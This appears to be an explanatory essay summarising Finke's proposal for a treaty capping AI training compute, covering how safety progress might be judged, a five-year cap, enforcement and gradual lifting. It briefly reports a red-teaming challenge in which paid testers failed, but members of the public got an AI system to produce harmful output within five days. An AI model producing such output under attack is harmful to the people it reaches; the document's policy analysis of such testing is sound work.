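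Progress in safety is the most relevant condition for relaxing the cap, but it is hard to define in a way that a government could check. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If an agreement had depended on the first test, governments might have relaxed the cap too soon. Companies with money at stake would also try to pass whatever test the agreement named, whether or not this made their models safer.

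Finke therefore proposes to settle the condition later. The parties would accept a five-year cap on training compute while a new organisation worked out the conditions under which development could safely continue. These would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. The parties would then have to agree to the conditions. If they could not, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

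Finke's plan is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before they agreed on any cuts. Finke reverses the order, setting limits first and conditions afterwards, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did. Governments could reach a first agreement without solving the hardest question, and they would learn how safety research fares under a cap.

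The weak point of the five-year cap is that extending it requires every party's consent, so the government most eager to resume training can end it by refusing. If the cap instead continued until everyone agreed to end it, the government that gained most from the freeze could keep it in place forever. Finke suggests that the agreement of some of the parties might be enough, but the United States and China would each be less likely to sign if other parties could outvote them.

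A known end date also weakens the threat of punishment. If inspectors need 18 months to find cheating, a government that starts three and a half years into a five-year agreement will escape notice until the agreement expires. Much of the preparation would be legal anyway, since a government could buy chips and build data centres while it waited for the agreement to end. The hope of renewal discourages cheating, because a country known to have cheated would find it harder to get another deal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was first due to last 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

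### Ending too early or never

A limit that ends too early may allow the disaster it was meant to prevent, and nobody could then restore the limit. One that lasts too long delays new medicines and economic growth, and gives countries outside the agreement time to catch up. Governments can correct a limit that lasts too long by lifting it, which is a reason to err in that direction, but only up to a point.

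Suppose that a disaster would be 100 times as bad as a year's delay. If another year under the cap would reduce the chance of disaster from 10% to 8%, it would prevent twice as much expected harm as the delay would cause, so the cap should continue. If it would reduce the chance only from 2% to 1.5%, it would prevent half as much harm as the delay would cause, and the cap should end. The decision therefore depends on how much another year would reduce the danger. If safety research had stalled, the cap would be hard to justify even if the danger were still large, unless the parties expected the research to recover. People who think AI could cause human extinction would consider a disaster far more than 100 times as bad as a year's delay, and would wait much longer for the same reduction in risk.

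Some people think governments should never allow AI above a certain level. A permanent rule has the advantage that nobody can plan for its expiry. But it would have to survive many changes of government, and countries that came to believe the danger had passed would have no lawful way to act on that belief.

How a cap ends also matters. If developers had kept their chips, lifting a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in one step would let them train models with at least 500 times as much computing, using the better algorithms researchers had found in the meantime. Finke prefers gradual increases. Tripling the cap every six months would return training to the scale of Grok 4 in about three years, and the parties could stop at any step if the new models behaved badly.
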